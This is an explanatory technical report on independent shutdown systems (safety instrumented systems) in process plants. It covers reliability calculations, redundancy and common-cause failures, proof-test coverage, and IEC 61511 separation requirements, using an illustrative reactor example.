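# Independent shutdown systems in automated plants: how they work, how they fail, and whether they can protect plants run by AI

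## What is a safety instrumented system?

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that stops a hazardous industrial process, or part of one, when a quantity such as pressure or temperature crosses a preset limit. It works alongside the control system, the equipment and software that keep the process at its operating point from minute to minute. Most of the time, the SIS takes no visible action. Oil and gas plants, chemical works, paper mills, drug and food factories and non-nuclear power stations use these systems. The main standard for them in these industries is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic equipment.

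Sensors measure the process, a logic solver compares the measurement with a limit, and a final element, usually a shutdown valve or a circuit breaker, acts on the process when the measurement crosses the limit. One complete chain against one hazard is a safety function (formally a safety instrumented function, or SIF), and a single SIS often carries out many of them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), which reproduces the IEC's guide to the first edition of IEC 61511, gives the example of a function that protects a reactor from overpressure by shutting the inlet valves. This report uses that reactor, with some details added, as its running example.

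For example, a liquid feed might react in a closed vessel and give off heat and gas. The control system reads the pressure from a transmitter, an instrument that turns pressure into an electrical signal, and moves the feed valve to hold the vessel at 10 bar. An alarm sounds at 11 bar. At 14 bar, a separate safety transmitter and logic solver shut a second valve in the same feed pipe. At 16 bar, the vessel's design pressure, a relief valve opens. The figures are illustrative, but their order follows the guide, which places the limit for automatic shutdown outside the normal operating range and below the dangerous value, with an allowance for measurement error and the system's response time.

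### One demand, step by step

Suppose the control system's pressure transmitter sticks at a reading slightly below 10 bar. The controller responds correctly to the false reading by opening the feed valve further. The extra feed increases the reaction, and the real pressure rises while the control screen shows nothing unusual. When the process reaches a condition that requires the safety function to act, engineers call it a demand. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide names control-system failure as an important cause of demands, including faults in the sensor, valve or controller. Start-up, maintenance errors, manual operation and loss of cooling water can also cause them.

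The alarm sounds at 11 bar because it has its own transmitter. An alarm that used the stuck transmitter would have stayed silent. For this reason, a plant can count an alarm as a safeguard under the guide only if the alarm's sensor is not used by the SIS or by a control loop whose failure would cause the demand. The plant also needs a written response to the alarm, a trained operator and enough time for the operator to act. If the operator closes the feed valve by hand, the event goes no further.

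Suppose the operator is busy with something else. At 14 bar the signal from the safety transmitter passes its limit, and the logic solver switches off its output. That output had been supplying current to a solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve that keeps compressed air on the shutdown valve's actuator. Without current, the solenoid valve vents the air and a heavy spring closes the shutdown valve. The feed stops, whatever command the controller is sending to its own valve. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. The shutdown valve stays shut even after the pressure falls, because an automatic restart could recreate the hazard. Restarting normally takes a deliberate action by the operator.

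If the shutdown valve sticks or the reaction has already gone too far, the pressure reaches 16 bar and lifts the spring-loaded disc of the relief valve, which releases the contents to a flare (a burner for waste gas) or to the open air. In older practice, plants often relied on the relief valve alone, and under the Bureau of Indian Standards guide, anyone who prefers instruments should have reasons that would survive a regulator's challenge. The guide's examples include a flare that is too small for the flow, contents that are too toxic to release, and heat-producing reactions, which can generate gas faster than a practical vent can carry it away.

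"Close the valve on high pressure" is still too vague for a designer, who needs to know how quickly and how completely the flow must stop. In some heating applications it is enough to cut the steam flow below a tenth of normal within a minute, while other hazards require tight shut-off within seconds. The designer also needs a definition of the safe state, the condition of the process in which the hazard is under control. This specifies which flows run, which valves are open, and which pumps and stirrers turn. For the reactor, it might mean shutting off the feed but keeping the cooling water and stirrer on, because the feed already inside continues to give off heat. Switching everything off could make matters worse. Some processes have to pass through several intermediate states to reach a safe one, and a few stay safe only as long as something continues to control them, so an off switch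 alone would not protect them.

### Why loss of power leads to shutdown

A spring closes the reactor's shutdown valve unless both electricity and compressed air are available to hold it open. Engineers call this arrangement "de-energise to trip". A cut cable, a blown fuse, a loose terminal or a burst air line therefore closes the valve, just as a real trip would. The design is fail-safe in the sense that the most common ways of losing a signal all cause a shutdown.

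The drawback is the spurious trip, a shutdown when there is no hazard. It interrupts production, and demands on the safety system also arise during the restart that follows. Some equipment therefore works the other way round. In an "energise to trip" circuit, the output is unpowered in normal running and needs power to act. This is used where a false trip would do serious damage, as with a sprinkler system. A severed wire in such a circuit disables the protection without anyone noticing, so IEC 61511 requires monitoring of the circuit and a backup power supply. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide recommends keeping the wiring of these circuits separate from that of the control system, and suggests considering fire protection for the cables and a local manual means of reaching the safe state.

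De-energise to trip protects only against failures that look like a missing signal. It does not help when dried product has glued a shutdown valve open and the spring cannot move it, or when a safety transmitter's connection to the vessel has plugged and it keeps showing 10 bar whatever the real pressure. The standards call these dangerous failures. They stay hidden in normal running, because a valve that should be open looks the same whether or not it can close. Technicians find most of them through a proof test, in which they deliberately exercise the function. Without one, the failures can stay hidden until there is a demand on the function.

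### How long the safety system has

A trip that comes too late can't prevent the hazardous event, so the designer has to know the process safety time, which is how long the process takes to become dangerous after control is lost. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide and EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, both measure it from the failure of the process or its control system to the hazardous event, assuming the safety function does not act. EEMUA adds that the SIS should be fast enough under worst-case conditions.

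Suppose the reactor's transmitter sticks at minute 0. The pressure reaches 11 bar after 10 minutes, 14 bar after 20 and, because the reaction speeds up as it heats, 16 bar after 21. If the design pressure of 16 bar counts as the point of danger, the process safety time is 21 minutes. That end point is cautious, because manufacturers test vessels above their design pressure and the first result of exceeding it may be a leak rather than a burst. The safety function can use only the last of the 21 minutes, because it does not begin to act until the pressure passes 14 bar. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, calls the time before that point the "time to trip" and the time after it the available response time.

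Sources differ on when process safety time begins. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for a group of British instrument engineers, measures it from the trip point, because the moment of the original failure may be impossible to determine. Measured this way, the reactor's process safety time is one minute rather than 21. The choice matters because of a common rule of thumb that the safety function should respond within half the process safety time. Half of 21 minutes would allow a valve that takes ten minutes to close, and the reactor would reach 16 bar nine minutes before the valve had closed. Half of one minute gives a sensible limit of 30 seconds, so anyone who uses the rule needs to measure from the trip point.

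Dearden also asks why the fraction should be a half. His answer is that the margin pays for ageing: valves stick as deposits build up, sensors react more slowly, and the whole chain must still be quick enough on the last day before an overhaul. He models the response time of each part as

T × e^(G × M / 100)

where T is its response time when new, G its yearly slowing in per cent and M the years until someone restores it to new condition. The sum over sensor, logic solver and final element has to stay below the process safety time, less any delay from an inexact trip setting. Over ten years the half rule amounts to slowing of about 7% a year. For logic and electrical switchgear he suggests 0.5%, for sensors and valves on clean fluids 2%, and for fouling service 7% until experience supplies a better number.

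Suppose the reactor's new safety transmitter takes 2 seconds, its logic solver half a second and its valve, on a feed that leaves deposits, 20 seconds. With the transmitter on clean duty, ten years of slowing increases the total from 22.5 seconds to about 43. If pressure rises at 2 bar a minute, a 0.2 bar error in the trip setting takes 6 seconds off the 60 available. That leaves 54 seconds, so the design passes with 11 to spare. This margin must also cover the effects of feed already in the vessel after the valve has shut. Dearden offers his percentages "for want of anything better", so the result is more useful as a check on the design than as a forecast of how fast the valve will close in ten years' time.

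### Protection layers

A protection layer is a safeguard that engineers credit with stopping an accident sequence independently of whatever started it and of the other safeguards. In the reactor, the alarm and the operator who responds to it form one layer, the SIS is another, and the relief valve is a third. Other measures, such as containment walls and evacuation plans, limit the harm once something has escaped. A failed shutdown valve injures nobody while the control loop works, because an accident requires the loop and every layer behind it to fail. Engineers quantify the reliability of each layer, and they grade the reliability required of safety functions in four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4).

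The credit depends on the word "independently", which the Bureau of Indian Standards guide applies strictly. The reactor's pressure loop cannot count as protection against its own stuck transmitter. If a flow loop fails instead, a pressure loop in the same control system may earn some credit, provided it has its own transmitter, controller and vent valve to the flare. The guide also warns against treating a high-level trip as a second defence against overpressure, because the vessel may pass its pressure limit before the level sensor registers anything. Two devices with no shared electrical parts can still fail together because of conditions in the process. For example, if the reactor's product crystallises, it can plug the safety transmitter's connection and the relief valve's inlet in the same week.

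### Relays, safety computers and mechanical devices

The simplest version of the reactor's trip is a hardwired interlock. A pressure switch opens its contact at 14 bar, a relay drops out, and the solenoid valve loses its current. The interlock has no program, so to change the rule "no feed above 14 bar", somebody must go to the cabinet and change wires or adjust the switch. It also gives little indication of its faults, since a stuck switch looks like a working one until somebody tests it.

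A programmable SIS uses a safety-rated computer instead of relays. The computer can read three transmitters and take the middle value, raise an alarm when one drifts away from the others, log the order of events, and run many safety functions at once. But it can also have software errors, and it comes with an engineering workstation from which staff can load a new program or change variables in the existing one.

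A relief valve belongs to neither kind. It is purely mechanical, with no separate sensor, logic or power supply, and the dangerous pressure itself pushes it open. IEC 61511 counts it as a protection layer but not as part of the SIS. Because of its simple design, it responds only to pressure at one point, so it cannot shut off the feed when a temperature rises too fast.

Everyday terms don't follow these distinctions closely. An interlock is any rule, in wiring or in logic, that blocks or forces an action while some condition holds. Ordinary control software contains many interlocks, but a rule that prevents a pump from starting against a closed valve does not make the control system an SIS. A relay circuit can be a complete SIS if the plant specifies, tests and maintains it as one. Plants can also combine technologies. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide works through a case in which a software-based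 SIS and a simple relay SIS can each shut down the same unit, so that a fault peculiar to one technology need not disable both.

### The standards and the life cycle

The general standard is IEC 61508, which the IEC published in 1998 for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable equipment in any industry. Versions for particular sectors followed, including IEC 61511 for the process industries in 2003. Device manufacturers generally follow IEC 61508, while the people who design, assemble and run a plant's SIS follow IEC 61511. In the United States, the automation society ISA had its own standard from 1996. In 2004 it issued a version of IEC 61511 as ANSI/ISA 84.00.01, adding a "grandfather" clause that lets owners keep an older system if they determine and document that it is safe as designed, maintained, tested and operated. The second edition of IEC 61511, the IEC's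 *Functional safety* (2016), added requirements for security risk assessment and for managing changes, and expanded the rules on counting the control system as a protection layer.

Both editions arrange the work as a safety life cycle. It starts with a hazard and risk analysis, in which the reactor's engineers ask what could raise the pressure, how often and with what result. The IEC text gives preference to an inherently safe process where one is practicable, so the engineers might first consider a vessel that the reaction cannot overpressure. They then allocate the remaining risk to protection layers and write a safety requirements specification for the SIS, with its limits, response times, safe states and test intervals. Design and programming follow, then installation, commissioning and validation, which checks that the finished system meets the specification.

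Operation and maintenance take up most of the system's life. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide calls for periodic reviews in this phase to compare the plant's experience with the original assumptions. If the reactor trips on genuine high pressure more often than expected, the safety function may have to meet a higher integrity level than it was designed for. After a modification, engineers go back to the earlier steps it affects. The last phase is decommissioning. Before a technician disconnects the trip, someone has to establish that no neighbouring unit still depends on it.

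## How much risk does an independent shutdown path remove?

A shutdown system makes an accident rarer by a factor that depends on how often the system fails when needed. Suppose the reactor's control system loses control of the pressure once in ten years on average, and the trip works 99 times out of 100. The vessel then exceeds its design pressure about once in a thousand years, if nothing else intervenes. Engineers call the average chance that the trip fails when needed its probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is 0.01 here. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD, or 100 in this case.

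Multiplying how often the shutdown system is needed by its probability of failing on demand gives a valid accident rate only if the failure that creates the demand doesn't also disable the shutdown system. If the control and shutdown systems read the same transmitter, a single fault in it can do both. Sharing the transmitter can therefore add far more risk than a second shutdown valve removes.

### One device and its test interval

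Most of a trip's PFD comes from dangerous failures that stay hidden until a proof test. Let L be the rate of these failures in one device, per hour, and T the number of hours between tests. If the device works after every test and L stays constant, the chance that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−L × t). For small values this is very nearly L × t, so the chance rises in a straight line from zero just after a test to L × T just before the next one. A demand can come at any point along that line, so the average is what counts:

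PFD = L × T / 2

Put another way, a failure at a random moment between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average.

Failures that a device detects in itself add much less risk than undetected ones. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association, an industry group that promotes correct use of IEC 61508, works through a pressure trip using published failure rates. The pressure transmitter has 0.8 detected and 0.5 undetected dangerous failures per million hours. If repairs take eight hours, the detected failures add about 0.000006 to the PFD. With yearly tests, the undetected ones add about 0.0022, over 300 times as much. Self-checks in a transmitter are therefore valuable, provided somebody responds to the fault message.

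For the reactor's trip, with yearly tests (8,760 hours) and illustrative failure rates, the calculation looks like this:

| Part | Hidden dangerous failures per million hours | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | 1 | 0.0044 |
| Logic solver | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| Shutdown valve | 2 | 0.0088 |
| Whole trip | 3.1 | 0.0136 |

The parts' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) can be added because the trip fails if any one part fails, and the chance that two have failed at once is negligible. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the total PFD, which gives 74. The valve's failure rate is close to the 2.1 failures per million hours that the 61508 Association uses for a valve with its solenoid and actuator.

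The test interval matters as much as the hardware. Some plants test only during planned shutdowns, and the Bureau of Indian Standards guide gives three years as an example of that interval. Testing the reactor's shutdown system that rarely triples its probability of failing on demand to 0.041 and lowers the risk reduction factor to about 25.

### Safety integrity levels and how often the trip has to act

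Each of the four safety integrity levels is ten times stricter than the one below it. The standards use two scales, depending on how often the safety function has to act.

| Level | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
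| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

With a risk reduction factor of 74, the reactor's trip falls in SIL 1. The level applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve. A valve sold as "SIL 2" may be suitable for a SIL 2 function, but buying one does not raise the reactor's trip to that level.

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 defines low-demand operation as no more than one demand a year on average, and high-demand operation as more than one. In continuous operation, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal running, so its failure alone leads to an accident unless something intervenes in time. Most functions in process plants are low-demand. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide lists burner control and turbine speed control as functions that may be continuous.

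The second scale is necessary because the PFD greatly overstates the accident rate when demands are frequent. Suppose the reactor needed its trip every week. Multiplying 52 demands by the PFD of 0.0136 gives 0.7 accidents a year, yet the trip suffers a hidden failure only about once in 37 years. The next weekly demand would turn each hidden failure into an accident, and the yearly proof test would hardly ever find the failure first. The accident rate would therefore be about 0.027 a year, the same as the trip's failure rate.

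### A second valve and the beta factor

The valve accounts for almost two thirds of the trip's PFD, so an engineer who needs to reduce the risk by more than a factor of 74 might put a second shutdown valve in the same feed pipe. Either valve alone can stop the feed, which engineers call one-out-of-two voting, or 1oo2.

If the valves failed independently, the chance that both had failed t hours after a test would be (L × t)², which averages L²T²/3 over the test interval T. Squaring one valve's average would give L²T²/4, which is too low because both valves are most likely to be in a failed state at the same time, in the weeks just before their shared test. Lundteigen and Rausand show the same effect in average downtimes in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, with T/2 for the first device to fail and T/3 for the period in which two are down together.

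On this calculation the pair would have a PFD of 0.0001, some 86 times better than a single valve. That is far too optimistic. The valves handle the same feed, which can leave the same deposits in both, and one technician may make the same mistake on each. The beta factor (β) is the share of a device's failures that have a common cause. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2023), a guide to calculations for redundant systems, includes it as follows for two devices with yearly tests on the same day:

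PFD (1oo2) = ((1 − β) × L × T)² / 3 + β × L × T / 2

The first term is the chance that both valves fail by coincidence. The second is the single-device formula applied to the common-cause share, because against a common cause two valves are no better than one. The guide's general method also gives the formula for three devices of which any two must work (two-out-of-three, or 2oo3). Such a group fails when any two devices have failed, and there are three possible pairs, so the first term is three times as large:

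PFD (2oo3) = ((1 − β) × L × T)² + β × L × T / 2

If β is 10% for the reactor's valves, coincident failure contributes 0.00008 to the pair's PFD and common-cause failure contributes 0.00088. The total is about 0.00096, more than nine tenths of it from common cause. A third identical valve would reduce only the coincident-failure term. With the pair installed, the PFD of the whole trip falls to 0.0058, a risk reduction factor of 173, which puts it in SIL 2. The single transmitter now accounts for three quarters of the trip's PFD, so it should be improved next.

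The result depends heavily on β, which designers often take from a handbook. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. They suggested a β of 12% for shutdown valves and 15% for process transmitters, compared with 5% and 6% in the 2013 edition of an industry handbook. Some installations had no common-cause events in certain equipment groups, while others had an excessive share. For the reactor's valves, raising β from 5% to 12% more than doubles the pair's PFD, from 0.0005 to 0.0011.

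Engineers can lower β by using valves of different designs or by keeping the devices physically apart. They can also lower the pair's PFD by staggering the tests. If technicians test one valve in January and the other in July, and check both whenever they find a fault in one, a common-cause failure stays hidden for about half as long. By the 61508 Association's method, this halves the common-cause term and reduces the PFD from 0.00096 to about 0.0005, at almost no equipment cost.

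### What a shared transmitter costs

Layer of protection analysis is a common way to turn these figures into an accident rate. The analyst estimates how often one initiating event happens, then multiplies that frequency by the PFD of each protection layer that could stop the event from leading to an accident.

Suppose the reactor's control system fails in a way that raises the pressure 0.1 times a year. That is close to the lowest rate that IEC 61511 lets a designer assume for an ordinary control system. With the two-valve trip as the only layer behind it, the accident rate is

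0.1 × 0.0058 = 0.0006 a year

or about one accident in 1,700 years. The result is proportional to the demand rate, so a control system that failed twice as often, whether AI or conventional, would double it.

Now suppose the designer saves money by wiring one pressure transmitter to both the controller and the trip. A fifth of the control failures, 0.02 a year, come from this transmitter showing too low a pressure. In those cases the controller opens the feed valve and the logic solver receives the same low reading, so it never trips. The trip's PFD for those demands is 1:

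0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.0058 = 0.0205 a year

This is about one accident in 49 years, some 35 times the rate with separate transmitters and 15 times the rate with the original trip, which had only one valve but its own transmitter. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide requires analysts to calculate the total this way, by adding the dangerous failure rate of the shared parts directly to the hazard rate from all other sources.

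If a fraction f of demands also disable the trip, the trip's effective risk reduction factor can't exceed 1/f, however good its remaining parts are. In this example f is a fifth, so the limit is 5, which is below even the SIL 1 band. Even if only one demand in 173 disabled the trip, the accident rate would be about double what it would be if none did.

The error is easy to miss because the PFD calculation for the trip covers one transmitter, one logic solver and two valves in both designs, and gives 0.0058 each time. A reviewer will find the error only by comparing the causes of the demand with the parts of the trip.

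The same method shows how reliable the trip needs to be. Suppose the company tolerates one overpressure in 10,000 years, and the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten. The relief valve doesn't count, because its vent can't keep up with the reaction. Without the trip, the overpressure rate would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 a year, so the trip has to reduce it by a factor of at least 100. The single-valve design falls short, with a factor of 74, and the two-valve design passes. With the shared transmitter, the rate is about 0.002 a year, twenty times the limit, even though the alarm still has its own transmitter. All these inputs are illustrative, and in a real analysis the operator's one in ten would need as much scrutiny as the failure rates.

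### Voting and spurious trips

To improve on the reactor's single transmitter, a designer can add more and combine them in several ways, each with a different effect on spurious trips. Spurious trips come from "safe" failures, such as a transmitter whose signal jumps to maximum, and the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* uses a separate set of formulas for them.

Let S be the rate of safe failures in one transmitter. With 1oo2 voting, either transmitter can trip the plant, so the spurious trip rate is about 2S. With 2oo3 voting, a spurious trip occurs when one transmitter fails and one of the other two fails during the R hours it takes to repair the first. The spurious trip rate is therefore 3S × 2S × R, or 6S²R, plus about β × S for common-cause failures. With two-out-of-two voting (2oo2), both transmitters must signal a trip, so spurious trips are rare, but a single hidden failure disables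 the protection.

The table uses one dangerous hidden failure and one safe failure per million hours for each transmitter, a β of 10%, yearly tests and 24-hour repairs:

| Voting | PFD of the transmitters | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| One transmitter | 0.0044 | 0.009 |
| 1oo2 | 0.0005 | 0.018 |
| 2oo2 | 0.0088 | 0.0009 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |

Without common-cause failures, the 2oo3 group would be about three times as likely as the 1oo2 pair to miss a demand. But both have the same common-cause term, which makes their probabilities almost equal. The third transmitter therefore reduces safety very little here, and it cuts spurious trips by a factor of about twenty. It also lets the plant keep running with some protection while a technician repairs one of the three.

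The table slightly overstates the benefit of 2oo3. A shared cause is more likely to disable two devices out of three than both of two, so IEC 61508 multiplies β by 1.5 for this arrangement. In the 61508 Association's worked example, which has 2oo3 transmitters and 1oo2 valves, the correction lowers the risk reduction factor from 777 to 717. For the reactor, three transmitters and the two valves together raise the factor from 173 to about 470, with the corrected β applied to the transmitters.

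Choosing the number of valves is harder, because a second valve more than halves the missed trips but doubles the production lost to unwanted closures. The reactor's two shutdown valves are in series, so the feed stops if either closes by mistake. The 61508 Association uses a rate of 3.9 safe failures per million hours for a valve assembly, which means an unwanted closure about every 29 years for one valve and every 15 years for the pair.

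The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 notes that a spurious trip may be safe for one function and dangerous for another. For example, shutting off the reactor's feed unnecessarily could raise the pressure in the unit upstream.

### What the tests find

The PFD formulas above assume that a proof test finds every hidden failure, and real tests don't. Engineers call the share that a test reveals its coverage. The 61508 Association estimates the coverage for a shutdown valve by comparing the steps of the test with the ways in which such valves fail in OREDA, an oil-industry reliability database:

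| Way of failing | Share of failures | Step that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not close | 32% | Full closure |
| Structural defect | 24% | Visual inspection and full closure |
| Leaks when closed | 15% | Leak test |
| Closes too slowly | 11% | Timed closure |
| Other | 18% | Visual inspection, by assumption |

The example test omits only the leak test, so its coverage is 85%. A valve that moves smoothly to the closed position but still lets feed through would pass. That may be acceptable where the trip only has to reduce a flow, but not where the reactor needs tight shut-off.

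Failures that the test misses can stay in the valve until somebody replaces it or restores it to new condition. If C is the coverage and M is the time until then, the PFD of one device becomes

PFD = C × L × T / 2 + (1 − C) × L × M / 2

Suppose the reactor's single valve is tested yearly, the tests can find 85% of its failures, and the valve is replaced after ten years. The failures that tests can find contribute 0.0074 to its PFD, and the other 15% contribute 0.0131. The PFD is therefore 0.0206, instead of the 0.0088 that perfect tests would give. In the 61508 Association example, allowing for imperfect tests of all the parts lowers the risk reduction factor from 717 to 295 for the same hardware, a much larger drop than the correction to β caused.

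A full closure also interrupts production, so many plants add partial-stroke tests between full tests. The valve closes partway and reopens while the process keeps running. This shows that the solenoid valve releases the air, the spring can overcome the friction and the valve isn't stuck open. It can't show that the valve would close the rest of the way or seal. On the reactor's feed, the test would miss deposits on the valve seat.

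Suppose a monthly partial-stroke test finds 60% of the valve's hidden failures and a perfect yearly test finds the rest. The failures in the first group then stay hidden for half a month on average instead of half a year, and the valve's PFD falls from 0.0088 to 0.0039. For the trip with a single valve, this raises the risk reduction factor from 74 to 114, just enough for SIL 2 without a second valve. Testing more often than monthly would help little, because the other 40% of failures contribute 0.0035 to the PFD regardless of how often partial strokes are done.

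If the valve moves too far during the partial test, it causes the shutdown that the test was meant to avoid. Some plants fit a mechanical stop to prevent this, but then the valve can't close fully if a real demand comes during the test.

Test coverage is also a problem for sensors. Suppose a technician disconnects the reactor's safety transmitter and sends a simulated 14 bar signal to the logic solver. The valves close and the test record shows a pass, but the test has not checked the transmitter or the connection through which it senses the pressure. To find a plugged connection, the technician would have to apply pressure on the process side of it.

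### Faults that the formulas leave out

Even for ordinary wear and breakage, the calculated risk reduction is only approximate. The 61508 Association warns that failure rates for similar devices can be up to three times higher or lower than the norm, depending on the stresses where they are installed. If all the rates in the reactor's two-valve trip were three times higher, its risk reduction factor would fall from 173 to 56, which is in SIL 1. If they were three times lower, the factor would rise to about 520, well inside SIL 2. The trip is therefore probably SIL 2, but the calculation can't support a figure as exact as 173.

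Better data narrow the range somewhat. SINTEF's *PDS data handbook* (2021) gives separate failure rates for some sensors and valves by size, measuring principle and process service. A plant's own test records are better once there are enough of them, and the engineers should redo the calculation if those records differ from the handbook.

The formulas leave out design faults. Suppose a programmer enters the reactor's trip limit as 41 bar instead of 14. Nothing has worn out, so L stays the same and the calculated PFD is still 0.0058, but the real probability that the trip misses the demand is 1. Adding a second logic solver with the same program doesn't help, because it would have the same wrong limit. The proof test finds the mistake only if the technician compares the trip point with the safety requirements specification rather than with the number in the program.

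The standards call these systematic failures, and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 explains why they are hard to quantify. For a random hardware failure, engineers need only the failure rate, but for a systematic failure they need both the probability that the fault exists and the rate at which the condition that exposes it occurs. A faulty program might work for years and fail on the first day of a new product recipe. Both numbers are hard to estimate from experience, partly because engineers can permanently remove a design fault once they find it, which leaves no steady series of failures to count. The standard therefore favors qualitative methods for these faults, and relies on measures such as reviews, validation and competent staff to make them less likely.

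Some engineers still quantify part of the problem. *PDS method* (Lundteigen, 2007) describes a Norwegian approach that adds a "probability of test independent failure" to the PFD, for failures that the proof test does not reveal. If this probability were 0.001 for the reactor, the two-valve trip's factor would drop from 173 to 148. The same 0.001 would keep a function from reaching SIL 3, because it uses up the entire PFD that the band allows. Engineers choose the value largely by judgement, but leaving it out means assuming that it is zero.

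To account for this uncertainty, IEC 61511 prohibits claiming a probability of failure on demand below 0.00001 for a single safety function, whatever the reliability calculation gives, on the presumption that systematic and common-cause failures will limit real performance. Where a plant needs very high risk reduction, the Bureau of Indian Standards guide suggests considering several independent safety systems of lower integrity.

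The guide's example of a software-based SIS paired with a relay SIS shows how far engineers can rely on two systems being independent. The software-based system has a risk reduction factor of about 3,300. The guide rejects multiplying the factors for two copies of it, which would give more than ten million, because the copies would share technology, specification and maintenance practices. A relay system, with a factor of about 130, is a better second system. The combined factor is then 430,000 in theory, and the guide expects the real figure to be "somewhat less". It could be much less. If a shared cause, such as an error in the specification used for both systems, disabled them both on just one demand in 10,000, the combined factor would be below 10,000.

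## How separate do the standards require the safety system to be?

IEC 61511 requires designers to keep the SIS separate from the control system "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". Designers may therefore share a transmitter, a network or even a processor between the two systems if they show that the safety functions still reach their required reliability.

The requirements are in Part 1 of IEC 61511, whose current edition is 2.1. The IEC's consolidated text combines the second edition of February 2016 with a correction from later that year and an amendment of August 2017. The IEC (2026) now sells a pack named IEC 61511:2026, but its Part 1 is still the 2016 text with the 2017 amendment. The Bureau of Indian Standards makes the 2003 edition publicly available, but that edition has been superseded and some of its clause numbers have changed. The rules on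 the control system as a protection layer have moved from clause 9.4 to 9.3, and those on common causes from 9.5 to 9.4. The IEC's explanatory report of 2020 lists requirements for claiming a total risk reduction above 10,000 from instruments among the changes between the editions. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for a new edition of the general standard, IEC 61508, and the IEC draft of its Part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures.

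Since 1994, Ed Marszal has contributed to ISA 84, the American committee that works on the process-industry standard. He reads out and explains the current clauses in a podcast from Kenexis, the safety consultancy he runs.

### What clause 11.2 requires

Clause 11.2.4, the general rule on separation, applies wherever the company does not intend to qualify the control system itself to IEC 61511. Companies rarely qualify it, because they would then have to treat the whole control system as a safety system. Marszal points out that every change to a set point, the value at which a controller tries to hold the process, would then need approval and paperwork. An operator would have to wait for approval before running the reactor at 9.8 bar instead of 10.

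A note to the clause allows the two systems to exchange operating information, as long as this doesn't compromise the safety functions. Most of the information goes from the SIS to the operators' screens. According to Kenexis, two items routinely go the other way: bypasses, which temporarily disable a safety function, and resets, which allow a restart after a trip. An accidental bypass has the same effect as a dangerous failure, so the designer has to make sure a fault in the control system can't set a bypass.

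The SIS may also contain equipment that plays no part in tripping the plant. Suppose the reactor's shutdown valve has switches that show whether it is open or closed, and the logic solver raises an alarm when the valve's position does not match its command. The trip works without this alarm. If a fault in such extra hardware or software could disable a safety function, clause 11.2.2 requires engineers to treat the equipment as part of the SIS and design it to the highest integrity level among the functions it could affect. Clause 11.2.3 applies the same principle to parts that several safety functions share. On a fired heater, for example, many trips close the same fuel valves, so if one of those trips is SIL 3, the valves have to meet SIL 3 requirements.

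Clause 11.2.8 covers manual shutdown, which Kenexis says must be independent of the logic solver. A push-button wired directly into the power supply of the reactor's solenoid valve would meet this requirement, because it would cut the current even if the logic solver had frozen with its output switched on.

### When the two systems may share a transmitter or a valve

Clause 11.2.10 bars the control system from using any device that the SIS uses, unless the designer justifies the exception. Marszal expects that justification to be numerical and based on a fault tree. A fault tree works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The analyst then lists the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to produce the accident.

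Sharing a transmitter between the reactor's control loop and its trip made accidents about 35 times as frequent, because a single falsely low reading could then cause an accident. With separate transmitters, an accident requires at least two failures.

Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems*, an article by Scott Hayes of the automation firm Maverick Technologies, describes how the two systems can share a pair of transmitters. In its example, a tank has one level transmitter for control and another for safety. If both systems receive both signals, they can compare the readings and warn the operator of even a small difference, perhaps before the level has moved. A signal from either transmitter can also be used to close both the control valve and the safety valve. Hayes recommends that the safety logic solver power the transmitters and receive their signals first,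 then pass the measurement to the control system. With this wiring, a fault in the control system can't cut off the safety system's level readings. Hayes also recommends that the control system take the safe action if it stops receiving the measurement from the safety system.

For valves, the result depends on whether the shared valve is the only one the trip can close. Suppose the reactor's trip can close the feed control valve by venting its air, whatever the controller is commanding. Suppose also that 0.03 of the 0.1 control failures a year are this valve sticking open. Assume the control valve is as reliable as a shutdown valve, so the trip has a PFD of 0.0136 with one valve and 0.0058 with two.

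| Valves that the trip can close | Accidents a year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| Control valve only | 0.031 | 32 years |
| One separate shutdown valve | 0.0014 | 740 years |
| One separate shutdown valve and the control valve | 0.0008 | 1,200 years |
| Two separate shutdown valves | 0.0006 | 1,700 years |

If the trip acts only through the control valve, it can't prevent accidents when that valve sticks. This happens 0.03 times a year and accounts for almost all of the accident rate. If the plant has a separate shutdown valve, using the control valve as a backup provides most of the benefit of a second shutdown valve.

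All four figures assume that whatever jams the control valve doesn't also jam a shutdown valve. If deposits from the feed jammed every valve in the pipe in one out of ten stuck-valve cases, that would add 0.003 accidents a year, more than any of the last three totals. The fault tree for a shared device therefore also has to include causes that can disable separate devices.

### The assessment of common causes

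Clause 9.4 requires engineers to assess every protection layer, whether or not it shares equipment, for failures that could also affect another layer or the control system. The likelihood of these failures must be low enough compared with the reliability the layers need. In most cases the assessment may be qualitative or quantitative. It must cover the layers' independence, diversity (how differently they are built and work), physical separation and common causes of failure.

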